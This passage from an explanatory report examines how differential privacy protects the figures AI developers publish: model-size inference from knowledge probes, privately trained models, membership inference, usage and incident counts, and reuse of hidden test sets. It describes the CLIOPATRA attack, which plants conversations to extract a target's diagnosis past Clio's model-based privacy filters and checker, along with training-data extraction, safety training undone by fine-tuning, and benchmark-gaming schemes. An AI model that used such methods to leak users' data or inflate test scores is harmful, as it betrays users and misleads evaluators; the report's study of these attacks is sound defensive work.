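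A rival who began with the hundredfold range above would therefore narrow it to a tenfold one. The gain is modest, about one bit of information, but it comes from a single number.

The estimates for closed models are much less certain than these error rates suggest. Sturgeon and Chan, in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that the code for the first version of the study rounded negative scores up to zero within each tier, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by a factor of six. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers, which removes the rounding problem.

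| Estimate for GPT-5.5 | Parameters | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li, first version | 8.8 trillion | 2.9 to 26 trillion |
| Sturgeon and Chan, corrected | 1.5 trillion | 0.3 to 8.3 trillion |
| Li, revised version | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15 trillion |

Changing the scoring rule shifts the size estimates by more than the stated error for models of known size. Few open models have more than a trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest models depend on extrapolation. The revised method puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, but Li attributes the drop to the newer model refusing more questions, not to its being smaller. Sturgeon and Chan still consider the basic idea sound, and better questions could make the method more accurate.

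Noise designed to protect test questions would do almost nothing to hide a model's size. With about 1,300 questions and epsilon = 1, the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.08 percentage points, which changes the size estimate by about 1%. Hiding whether a model has 500 billion or a trillion parameters, one of the pairs of secrets in the previous section, takes much more noise. These sizes are 4.8 points apart on Li's line, so the noise needs a scale of 4.8 points at epsilon = 1, even if only one score is published.

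Adding noise to published scores or keeping them secret would not hide the size of a model that anyone can use. Li asked the models the questions himself instead of relying on published scores, and outsiders can also estimate size from a model's price and speed. Noise or secrecy could make a difference for a model that a developer uses only internally, because published scores may be the only evidence outsiders have.

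Publishing the answers to individual questions would reveal more than an overall score does. Li also compared how often two models gave the same wrong answers about obscure facts. This helped show whether they shared weights, differed only in later training or came from separate training runs. For example, the comparison suggested that OpenAI had retrained its model for each successive release from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Overall scores can't support this test because they don't show which mistakes a model made.

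An estimate of a model's size isn't enough to work out how much computing power went into training it, since a developer can train equally large models on very different amounts of text. It also gives little information about the mix of training data. Aggregates can reveal a mix in principle, as in the earlier experiment with census incomes, but the attacker in that experiment could practise on sample groups with known answers. To do the same, a rival would need many frontier models with known training mixes.

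### Training a model with differential privacy

Unlike a model's weights, training data consists of many separate records, which is the kind of data differential privacy was designed to protect. A developer can apply the guarantee during training instead of adding noise to each score afterwards.

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The software takes a batch of examples, works out how to change the weights to predict each example better, and moves the weights in the average direction. Private training caps the size of each example's proposed change, sums the capped changes, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before updating the weights. The cap sets the sensitivity of each step, and composition gives the total privacy loss over the run.

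The finished weights then satisfy differential privacy with respect to the training records, and the developer can publish them without weakening this guarantee. It can also publish any number of evaluation scores, because an evaluation that uses only the model is post-processing.

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If epsilon is 2 and we ignore delta, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular text was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most 6.9%, no matter what they learned from the model.

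The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. A long document fills several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate unit. Seven identical sequences have a larger delta and a combined epsilon of up to 14, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of 1.2 million. A person whose name appears on thousands of web pages gets no meaningful guarantee.

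Delta is also less reassuring than it looks, because it is roughly one divided by the number of sequences in the training dataset, which contains 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences. By itself, a delta this large would allow the procedure described earlier that prints one random record in full. Gaussian noise doesn't fail in that way, and the same training run would satisfy a much smaller delta with a somewhat larger epsilon, but readers can't tell this from the published epsilon and delta alone.

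Training with differential privacy greatly reduced the model's quality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests for this model, a similar model trained without privacy, and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) | Social situations (SIQA) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 46.2 | 11.2 |
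| Gemma 3 1B, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | – | 6.0 |

*VaultGemma* describes the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The gap is especially large for trivia, which makes sense because a rare fact appears in few records and the noise is meant to hide the effect of any one record.

Much of the difficulty comes from the amount of noise. Google added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the cap to each of the billion parameters, so the noise's overall length was about 19,000 times the cap. Each step used a batch of about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise from drowning out the examples. The run took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips.

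Google Research announced VaultGemma as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy, and no larger one appears to have come out since. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026) still presented it as the example of private training at production scale. Frontier models are probably hundreds or thousands of times larger, so nobody knows what drawbacks this protection would have at that scale.

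Private training may also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 355 articles on science and AI were newer than the model's original training data. The researchers then had the model write articles on those 355 subjects and used another model to check the claims. On AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were accurate without privacy, 33.8% at epsilon = 16 and 31.6% at epsilon = 8. The model scored 32.9% before this further training, so private training at epsilon = 8 brought no measurable improvement on these topics. The differences were smaller for science articles, and the result at epsilon = 16 on AI topics was not statistically significant. But human reviewers also found more unsupported claims from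 the private model.

Ramesh and colleagues found a larger gap when they compared VaultGemma with Google's non-private models. A developer that adopted private training so it could publish its safety scores freely might therefore get worse scores.

Private training would also provide more protection than the scores require. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that private training defends against someone who holds the weights, while users of a deployed model see only its outputs. People who see only published scores learn even less than those users do.

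### When an evaluation uses the training data again

Some evaluations of a privately trained model use its training data again, so they aren't post-processing. To measure how much VaultGemma had memorised, Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. It found no exact or close matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some text.

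This test compares the model with its own training data, so the epsilon of 2 doesn't cover the result. Once the model is fixed, changing one training passage changes the number of matches by at most 1, so a small amount of Laplace noise, with a scale of one match in a million, would protect the count at epsilon = 1, for a total epsilon of 3. Google's finding of zero matches poses little danger, but a developer that publishes exact memorisation rates every month adds privacy loss that its training guarantee doesn't cover.

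Software around the model can cause the same problem. *From Models to Services* cites work showing that filters and other components can invalidate a guarantee proved for the model alone. If a product blocks any answer that copies a training document, its filter has to consult the training data, so evaluating the whole product could reveal what is in that data even though the model itself is private.

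### Why noise can't rescue an ordinary model

Frontier developers don't appear to train their main models with differential privacy. Nobody can state a useful epsilon for the scores of a model trained without it, because one training record could in theory move a score across its whole range.

With the Laplace noise required at epsilon = 1, a true score of 50% would come out below 0% or above 100% about 61% of the time. Testing the model on more questions doesn't reduce the noise needed, because the noise has to hide a change in the model rather than a change in the test.

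Differential privacy has to cover the record with the largest effect on a score, not just a typical web page, whose effect is surely tiny. Small amounts of training data can have large effects. *From Models to Services* cites researchers who overcame GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with 10 fine-tuning examples. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.) This result shows why a developer can't just assume that a record's effect is small, although it isn't evidence about one record among billions.

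The developer could instead try to measure how much the score changes when records in its actual training set change. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe methods that use a smoothed version of this "local" sensitivity when the worst case over all datasets would require too much noise. For a frontier model, the developer would have to retrain with different records removed or replaced, and would still need a bound for the changes it hadn't tried.

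A developer could also split the data into 100 parts, train a model on each and publish the average score. Each record then affects only one model, so the sensitivity falls to 1 point. But the average would describe 100 weaker models that nobody uses.

### Detecting whether a record was in the data

An attack may fail even when no guarantee rules it out. Researchers judge the actual danger using membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in a dataset.

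The idea goes back to a 2008 discovery in genetics. Research groups used to publish how common each genetic variant was among the patients in a study, because they assumed such averages were anonymous. Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who had a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person was in the study. At each position in the genome, the attacker checks whether the published frequency is slightly closer to the person's own variant than the frequency in the general population is. One position provides almost no evidence, but the evidence adds up over many thousands. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such frequencies from its public databases.

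The attack becomes more accurate as the number of statistics grows relative to the number of people. With m independent averages over n people, the total evidence separates members from non-members by about √(m/n) standard deviations. For 10,000 positions and 1,000 patients, the separation is about 3.2 standard deviations, and an attacker who starts at even odds guesses membership correctly about 94% of the time.

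Evaluation scores aren't averages over training records, so the formula gives only a rough comparison. If they were such averages, 1,000 scores about a model trained on 13 billion sequences would separate members from non-members by 0.0003 standard deviations, and an attacker would guess membership correctly about 50.006% of the time. This is good reason to think broad scores are harmless to a typical record, but it doesn't guarantee that they're harmless to an unusual one.

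Attacks on language models use much more detailed information than published scores. They usually rely on the probability the model assigns to each word of a text, since these probabilities tend to be higher for text in the training data. Even so, *From Models to Services* reports that a large evaluation tested membership inference, which tries to identify whether a text was in the training data, and found it barely better than guessing on pretraining data. Many earlier successes came from differences between the texts used as members and non-members. If all the non-members are newer, for example, an attacker can separate them by date without detecting membership.

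Fine-tuning data is much more exposed because the dataset is smaller and training often repeats it. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested attacks on a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in four ways. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The table shows average AUCs for fine-tuning data similar to the model's original training data.

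| Attack | No privacy | Epsilon = 8 | Epsilon = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest, using a model trained the same way on similar data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Weaker, using only the original model for comparison | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Without differential privacy, even the weaker attack worked almost perfectly. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at epsilon = 8 nearly stopped it, although the guarantee at that level allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 3,000.

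The 0.64 is suspiciously high, however, because at epsilon = 0.1 and a tiny delta, no attack should average much above 0.55 if the two groups of texts differ only in whether the model trained on them. Something else must be contributing, perhaps other differences between the texts or chance in a small test. With full fine-tuning on three of the four datasets, the strongest attack even did slightly better at epsilon = 0.1 than at 8. These numbers are good evidence that unprotected fine-tuning leaks membership, but weaker evidence about how much leakage remains at a very small epsilon.

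None of the membership inference studies listed in *From Models to Services* attacked a commercial service. This is partly because outsiders can't check whether an attack worked. Marek and colleagues explain that closed models don't return the detailed probabilities the attacks need, and their developers don't disclose what was in the training data.

Pillutla and colleagues note that researchers have extracted exact copies of training data from commercial models just by querying them. According to *From Models to Services*, one such attack made ChatGPT emit training data at about 150 times the normal rate. Developers can reduce the risk with defences that carry no formal guarantee. In tests on books, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) found that a combination of these defences cut the extractable share from 20% to 0.4% for one open model. Training with differential privacy also helped,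 but lowering an already small epsilon brought little further benefit. All these attacks need access to the model, so a table of scores wouldn't be enough.

### Statistics about a single document

A percentage calculated over many passages can reveal whether a particular source was in the training data if all the passages come from that source. If a developer reports that its model completed 40% of the passages from one unpublished novel word for word, readers can be almost certain that the model was trained on the novel. They would learn little about any one book from a report that the model correctly completed 3% of a million passages from a broad collection.

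Li gives an example involving Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In 2024, GPT-4o could recognize the contest but produced false names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenge titles from the 2023 contest. It could hardly have produced them by chance, so the training data almost certainly included the contest's own pages or something based on them. A reader who saw only a score of 19 correct titles could have drawn the same conclusion.

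The risk therefore depends on how many independent sources could explain a score, not on how many questions went into it. Even a score based on thousands of questions could point to a single archive if all the questions were drawn from it. The risk also grows as a developer divides its results more finely. A score for general medical knowledge could reflect many books and websites, but a score for one clinic's findings could suggest that the model was trained on that clinic's records.

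### Comparing scores before and after a data change

Readers can also learn something specific by subtracting one broad score from another, as they could with the new employee in the cancer example. Suppose a developer publishes a model's score on 200 questions about articles in a particular medical journal. Six months later it releases an update, and the score rises from 41% to 68% while scores on other medical questions hardly change. A rival could reasonably infer that the developer had added the journal's archive to its training data, and perhaps that it had signed a licensing deal.

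Noise that protects individual test questions wouldn't hide the 27-point rise, because at epsilon = 1 the noise on each score has a scale of only half a point. Training both models with differential privacy wouldn't reliably hide it either. If the archive fills 5,000 sequences and each has an epsilon of 2, the epsilon for the whole archive is 10,000, which provides no meaningful guarantee. The developer would have to designate the archive as a secret and add noise in proportion to the archive's effect on the score.

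Removing data can be just as revealing. Suppose an author demands that a developer delete her novel. To show that it has complied, the developer publishes the share of the novel's passages that the model can complete, which was 30% before the deletion and 0% after. Readers could learn almost nothing from the second figure alone, but the two figures together confirm that the first model was trained on the novel.

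The comparison reveals much less about a single ordinary document. If removing the document leaves the model with one fewer correct answer out of 200, the score falls by half a percentage point, and retraining alone could easily change it that much by chance. Under private training, composition also limits what the comparison can reveal. A sequence used in two separate runs, each with an epsilon of 2, has a total epsilon of at most 4, however many scores the developer publishes for both models.

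Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from comparing two versions of a model, since developers rarely change only one thing. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8, accuracy on Li's factual questions fell from 73.5% to 61.9%. The drop probably came from the newer model refusing to answer more often, but someone looking for deleted data might take it as evidence that the developer removed a lot.

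## How well does a budget protect the users behind usage and incident statistics?

Usage statistics are more like a census than any other figures that frontier developers publish. They count millions of people, each of whom changes a total only slightly, and the main concern is protecting those people's privacy rather than secrets about a model.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put each of the 0.15% groups at 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported over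 900 million weekly users but gave no new rates, so the examples below use the October 2025 figures.

### Noise on a count of 1.2 million

If OpenAI published 1,000 counts like this one for a single week, under a total epsilon of 1 for each user, each count would get an epsilon of 0.001. One user changes a count by at most 1, so the Laplace noise would have a scale of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400, or 0.12% of 1.2 million. OpenAI's rounding of the rate to 0.15% can cause a larger error, shifting the implied number of people by up to 40,000.

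Measurement errors are also likely to be much larger than the noise. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the reported numbers. If its software wrongly flagged another 0.01% of users, the count would rise by 80,000, more than 50 times the typical noise.

The relative error is larger for smaller counts. On the same terms, the 75,027 child exploitation reports that OpenAI filed in the first half of 2025 would carry an error of about 2%, if each user could account for only one report. A count of three incidents would be unusable, because the published figure would be negative about half the time and within three of the true value only 0.3% of the time. This is one reason to consider publishing exact counts of rare, severe incidents.

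These calculations assume that OpenAI counts every user. If it estimated the rate from a random sample of a million users, the category would contain only about 1,500 of them. Sampling reduces the privacy loss, because most users aren't in the sample and nobody outside OpenAI knows who is. With one user in 800 sampled, a total epsilon of about 7.2 within the sample gives a total of 1 for the whole population. But dividing the 7.2 among 1,000 counts still adds noise to each with a standard deviation of about 196, or 13% of the 1,500. A developer that wants to publish many figures under a small budget should therefore count everyone, or at least use a much larger sample.

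### Capping what each user contributes

One person can change a count of users by at most one, but can change a count of messages by as many messages as they send. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and one person can send hundreds of these. The publisher therefore has to cap how many messages each person adds to the count, just as it would cap each person's contribution to a sum of incomes.

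With a contribution cap, the software counts at most, say, 10 flagged messages per user, which makes the sensitivity 10. In an invented week, 1.2 million people send flagged messages. Of these people, 90% send 3 each, 9% send 15 and 1% send 200, for a true total of 7.26 million messages. The table shows three caps, again with an epsilon of 0.001 for this count.

| Cap per user | Total after capping | Messages left out | Standard deviation of the noise |
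| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.44 million | 39% | 14,000 |
| 100 | 6.06 million | 17% | 141,000 |
| 200 | 7.26 million | None | 283,000 |

With this many users, a low cap distorts the total far more than the noise does. It also removes messages from the heaviest users, who may be the people most at risk. The publisher has to choose the cap in advance, from public data or with part of the budget, and disclose it. It can't avoid the distortion by setting the cap at the largest number of messages anyone sent, because that number depends on one person's data.

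Caps can also limit how many statistics count the same person. The noise had a standard deviation of 1,400 because one user could appear in all 1,000 categories. If the software counted each user in at most five categories, one person could change the counts by no more than 5 in total, and the standard deviation would fall to about 7. A count of 1,000 people would then be quite accurate, but a count of three would still be useless.

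### Protecting users or protecting messages

OpenAI already uses differential privacy for some of its usage statistics. In February, OpenAI (2026) launched OpenAI Signals, a public set of figures, updated quarterly, about who uses ChatGPT and for what. OpenAI adds noise to the figures and withholds those about small groups. Signals covers topics such as work and learning, not safety incidents.

OpenAI has not been clear enough about whether the privacy guarantee for Signals covers each message or each person. Its data dictionary for Signals promises "message-level privacy", but an early version of *Download data and methodology* described the noise as hiding whether "any single individual (or small group)" was present. Under a message-level guarantee, someone with 100 messages in the data would get only the weaker protection that applies to a group of 100 messages.

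Sampling probably makes the difference between message-level and user-level protection small for most people. For its first release, OpenAI sampled 100,000 conversations from each month. With 800 million weekly users, at most about one in 8,000 could be in a given month's sample, and few of those would appear in it twice. But an account that sends thousands of times as many messages as average could appear repeatedly, and a message-level guarantee doesn't cover all its messages together.

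Even a user-level guarantee usually covers an account rather than a person, because the account is what a developer can identify. For a person with three accounts, epsilon can be up to three times as large.

### Figures that come out every week

A person with a lasting problem may be counted in the same category every week, so the publisher has to split one budget across all the weeks to protect everything that person does. The choice of accounting method then matters a great deal. This table continues the example of 1,000 weekly counts, each of about 1.2 million users, with a total epsilon of 1. The Gaussian column uses the zCDP conversion and a delta of 10⁻¹², which is small enough for hundreds of millions of users.

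| Period covered by the budget | Number of counts | Error with Laplace noise, epsilons added | Error with Gaussian noise, zCDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 1,000 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| One year | 52,000 | 6.1% | 0.14% |
| Ten years | 520,000 | 61% | 0.45% |

A fixed budget could therefore cover a decade of weekly figures about common behaviour, provided the publisher planned for 520,000 counts from the start. The publisher could instead protect only what a user does in any one week and start a new budget each Monday. This is simpler, and the publisher never runs out of budget, but the total epsilon for someone who appears in the data for 52 weeks can be up to 52 times the weekly epsilon.

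Running totals need a different method. Suppose a developer reports every day how many users it has ever referred to a crisis line, counting each user once, on the day of their first referral. Each user then affects that day's total and every later one. Over 1,024 days, with a total rho of 0.5, adding fresh Gaussian noise to each total would require a standard deviation of 32. Adding noise to each day's new referrals and summing the results is no more accurate by the last day, because the 1,024 small errors also add up to a standard deviation of 32.

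The standard method for this, often called the binary tree mechanism, adds noise to blocks of days. It makes a noisy count for each day, each consecutive block of two days, each block of four and so on up to all 1,024. The total through day 100 is then the sum of three blocks: days 1 to 64, 65 to 96 and 97 to 100. Each day belongs to 11 blocks, so adding or removing one user changes 11 counts by 1. The combined sensitivity is √11, and each block needs noise with a standard deviation of about 3.3. No total requires more than 10 blocks, so the error in any total has a standard deviation of at most about 10.5, a third of what the simpler methods give. The advantage grows with time because doubling the number of days adds only one more level of blocks.

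A developer can use up privacy budget unexpectedly by changing its definitions. OpenAI expects to keep refining its categories for mental health conversations, and its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages going back to July 2024. If a developer reclassifies old messages with better software and publishes new figures, it uses the same people's data again.

### Clio's layers of protection

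Counts work only for categories that somebody has thought of. To discover new kinds of use and misuse, developers also need descriptions of what people are doing. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) presents Anthropic's system for this purpose, now called Anthropic Insights. A language model summarises each conversation, other software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. The system helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, a pattern that no single conversation would have revealed.

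Clio protects privacy in four layers. The first model has instructions to leave out private information. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes clusters has similar instructions to the first, and another model checks the descriptions and removes any that seem to reveal something private. In Anthropic's audit of 5,000 conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy but found it hard to apply to rich written descriptions.

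*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tests these layers of protection on 3,000 synthetic conversations, some planted with invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings. Summaries that quoted conversations revealed planted strings in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. With a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and automatic redaction, no planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The second result is weak evidence because the redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings themselves. Mehta notes that such rules miss paraphrased details. A description like "the only dentist in a certain village" has no fixed pattern to search for.

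Minimum sizes also don't always stop readers from calculating a withheld figure by subtraction. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if Anthropic withholds that figure. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it leads to something sensitive about an identifiable person. Adding noise to the counts would prevent exact subtraction.

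### Urania's guarantee and its price

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a Google system that does a similar job with differential privacy from beginning to end. In Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, the company objects that protections like Clio's are hard to formalise and may not hold up as models change. Urania's guarantee doesn't depend on whether a language model follows its instructions:

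1. Software turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a differentially private method finds the centres of the clusters.
2. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, adds noise to the cluster sizes and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of roughly 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster and adds noise.
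4. A language model writes a summary from the most common keywords alone. It never sees the conversations at this stage, so the summary is post-processing.

The total epsilon is the sum of the epsilons for the centres, the sizes and the keywords. Only the centres also have a delta. Drawing up the keyword list from the same conversations, rather than from a public dataset, would use more of the privacy budget.

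Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of a simplified version of Clio on the same conversations, and concluded that Urania extracts meaningful insights. Because the code for Anthropic's own system wasn't public, the comparison can't show exactly how Urania performs against it. Urania's design also limits how much detail its summaries can keep. Each conversation can change five keyword counts by 1, so with an epsilon of 1 for the keywords, the noise on each count has a scale of 5. With 200 keywords on the list, the highest noisy count for a keyword that nobody used would typically be about 25. In a cluster of 150 conversations, a real keyword therefore needs to appear in well over 25 of them to stand out reliably. Larger clusters would ease the problem, but the summaries would still miss a new kind of misuse if it appeared in only a dozen conversations or if the keyword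 list had no word for it, and new misuse is among the things a safety team most wants to find.

Urania protects individual conversations, so its formal guarantee is weaker for regular users than for occasional ones. To protect users, the developer could include only a few conversations from each user or treat everything a user wrote as a single record.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can defeat several of Clio's layers at once by adding their own conversations to the data. The attack was run on a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. The copy contained real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, and the targets were 100 synthetic medical chats. In the basic test, the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to use the published summaries to pick the target's disease from a list.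 The attacker could decline to guess.

| Models running Clio | Other chats in the data | Symptoms known | Targets for whom the attacker guessed | Guesses that were correct | Correct without seeing the summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1,000 | 1 | 65% | 98.4% | 20% |
| Claude | 1,000 | 1 | 17% | 100% | 23.5% |
| Claude | 100,000 | 5 | 2% | 100% | 53.2% |

The 65% headline result comes from Qwen models, for which nobody had tuned Clio's instructions. The attack worked much less often with Claude models, and in the largest test it succeeded on only two chats. But the safety of 98 others doesn't help a person whose diagnosis leaks. In the smaller Claude test, all 17 guesses were correct, which is good evidence that the attack can make an attacker nearly certain, at least on a small dataset.

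These tests left out Clio's final automatic check. Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately and found that it missed major leaks. They also disguised the attack so that it hid the disease in harmless-looking summaries. Obvious personal details appeared in at most about 15% of the summaries this version targeted, so a human reviewer could easily overlook the leak.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the overall risk but questioned how feasible the attack was in practice. It was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to the system. Annamalai and colleagues doubted that such measures would be enough without a formal guarantee. (Peter Kairouz, a Google researcher, worked on both the attack and Urania, the competing design.)

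### Anthropic's pilot and the dispute over its audit

Anthropic (2026) reported in August on a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers saw only aggregated results, which Anthropic also published. The company hopes to expand the programme.

Before publication, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters, two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users or otherwise violate its threat model, the list of attacks it wants to prevent. They linked one cluster to a popular open source project but not to any person, and they couldn't violate the threat model. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

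The audit is useful evidence about attackers who only read the published data, but it provides little evidence about CLIOPATRA because the specialists received finished clusters and couldn't add conversations beforehand. Anthropic does discuss this kind of attack in its threat model and considers it "extremely difficult in practice" because the attacker wouldn't know the research question or the dates in advance, most planted conversations wouldn't be in the random sample, and the rest would have to get past automated and human review.

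Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have the missing information about a study's design. They add that malicious actors reportedly do put millions of conversations into Claude. Anthropic's own reports of distillation campaigns support this second point.

Anthropic's best defence is probably sampling. If a study included one conversation in 1,000, a particular person's conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being in the data, and an attacker couldn't raise that chance by planting conversations. An attacker looking for one named person would nearly always fail, but one willing to accept any of several thousand victims would have a much better chance. Sampling also protects people less as studies accumulate, because each study is another chance for their conversations to be included. Anthropic draws a separate sample for each study and says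 it would reconsider its analysis if it followed the same users over time, but it has no running total of privacy loss to use in deciding when to stop.

Raising the minimum cluster size protects less against this attack than against a passive reader, because the attacker can supply some of the conversations and accounts that count towards the minimum. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee for one record holds even if an attacker wrote all the others.

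How well a differential privacy guarantee protects users depends on epsilon. In the basic CLIOPATRA test, an attacker who had to guess every time without seeing any summaries was right about 22% of the time. If the summaries came from a system like Urania with an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, planted conversations could raise this to at most 60%. At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit would be 24%. Both limits apply to a patient who had one conversation. If the patient had ten conversations, the total epsilon in the first case would be 10, and the guarantee would no longer rule out near-certain discovery.

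## Can a budget keep a test set usable through repeated publication of scores?

An evaluator's hidden test questions need protection for a different reason than users do. If a developer learns too much about a test, its scores no longer measure how the model would do on other questions. The protected unit is the test question, which needed the least noise of the units compared earlier. The evaluator doesn't have to hide anything about the model.

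### How a test wears out without a leak

A developer that never sees the test questions can still fit its models to the test by using earlier scores to choose later models. Every score is partly luck. A model that would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly will typically score between 68.5% and 71.5% on a particular set of 1,000. If the developer tries 100 equally good versions with independent luck, the best one will score about 73.6%, but that improvement would disappear on new questions. Fitting models to a test in this way is called overfitting, and the study of how to prevent it when earlier results guide later choices is called adaptive data analysis.

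Combining sets of answers can inflate a score more than picking the best set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on tests with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of the kept sets. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance on this test, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score. On new questions, the attacker would be right only half the time.

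Ordinary-looking research can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 test records and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst chose 500 variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. It scored 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

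### Why differential privacy helps

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 questions at random from a large pool and publishes scores with a total epsilon of 0.1. Whatever the developer does with the scores is post-processing, so its choice of a final model is differentially private too. Replacing one test question would change the probability that the developer chooses any particular model by a factor of at most exp(0.1), or 1.105. The final model is therefore at most 1.105 times as likely to get a test question right as it would be if that question had not been on the test. If it would answer 50% of new questions correctly, its score on the test can average at most about 55%.

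Dwork and colleagues also bound the chance of a large error. At a total epsilon of 0.1, the exact score on 1,000 questions has at most a 0.03% chance of being off by 10 points or more. Both guarantees apply only to new questions from the same pool, so they don't show how a model would handle a new kind of attack.

On a test of 1,000 questions, one question changes the score by at most 0.1 percentage points. If each release has an epsilon of 0.1, the Laplace noise has a scale of one point and a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A score near 50% already has a standard deviation of 1.6 points from the choice of questions, and the noise raises the total to 2.1. That is a modest loss of accuracy for one score, but the privacy losses add up across releases. The table shows roughly what the random-answer attack would achieve on this test, although its true accuracy is always 50%.

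| Random submissions | Final score if the evaluator gives exact scores | Final score if it adds noise | Total epsilon with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 1 |
| 100 | 57% | 56% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 71% | 67% | 100 |

Noise of this size barely slows the attack, although it does stop a developer from changing one answer and checking whether the score moves by 0.1 points. Most of the protection comes from the budget, since a cap of 1 would end the series after ten releases. The budget has to cover every score the developer sees, including unpublished ones.

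*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) summarises how errors grow with the number of questions an analyst asks about a dataset. Its formulas imply the following worst-case test set sizes for k scores at a fixed accuracy.

| How the developer chooses its models | Test size grows like | Increase needed to go from 100 scores to 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing any scores | log k | 2 times |
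| Using earlier exact scores | k | 100 times |
| Using earlier scores with Gaussian noise | √k | 10 times |

### The reusable holdout

A holdout set is data kept back for testing. The developer has a training set from the same pool, and the evaluator has both sets. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals information about the holdout only when the developer needs a correction.

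1. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as 4 points, adds Laplace noise to it, and decides how many corrections it will give.
2. For each model, it compares the scores on the two sets, with fresh noise in the comparison.
3. If they differ by less than the noisy threshold, it reports the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with noise, uses up one correction and draws new noise for the threshold.
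5. It stops answering when it has no corrections left.

The total epsilon is 2B/(σn), where B is the number of corrections, σ is the scale of the noise on a reported score and n is the number of holdout questions. With 1,000 questions and noise of one percentage point, each correction adds 0.2 to the total, and agreements add nothing. A developer whose models rarely overfit the training set can therefore get many more answers than under the simple method.

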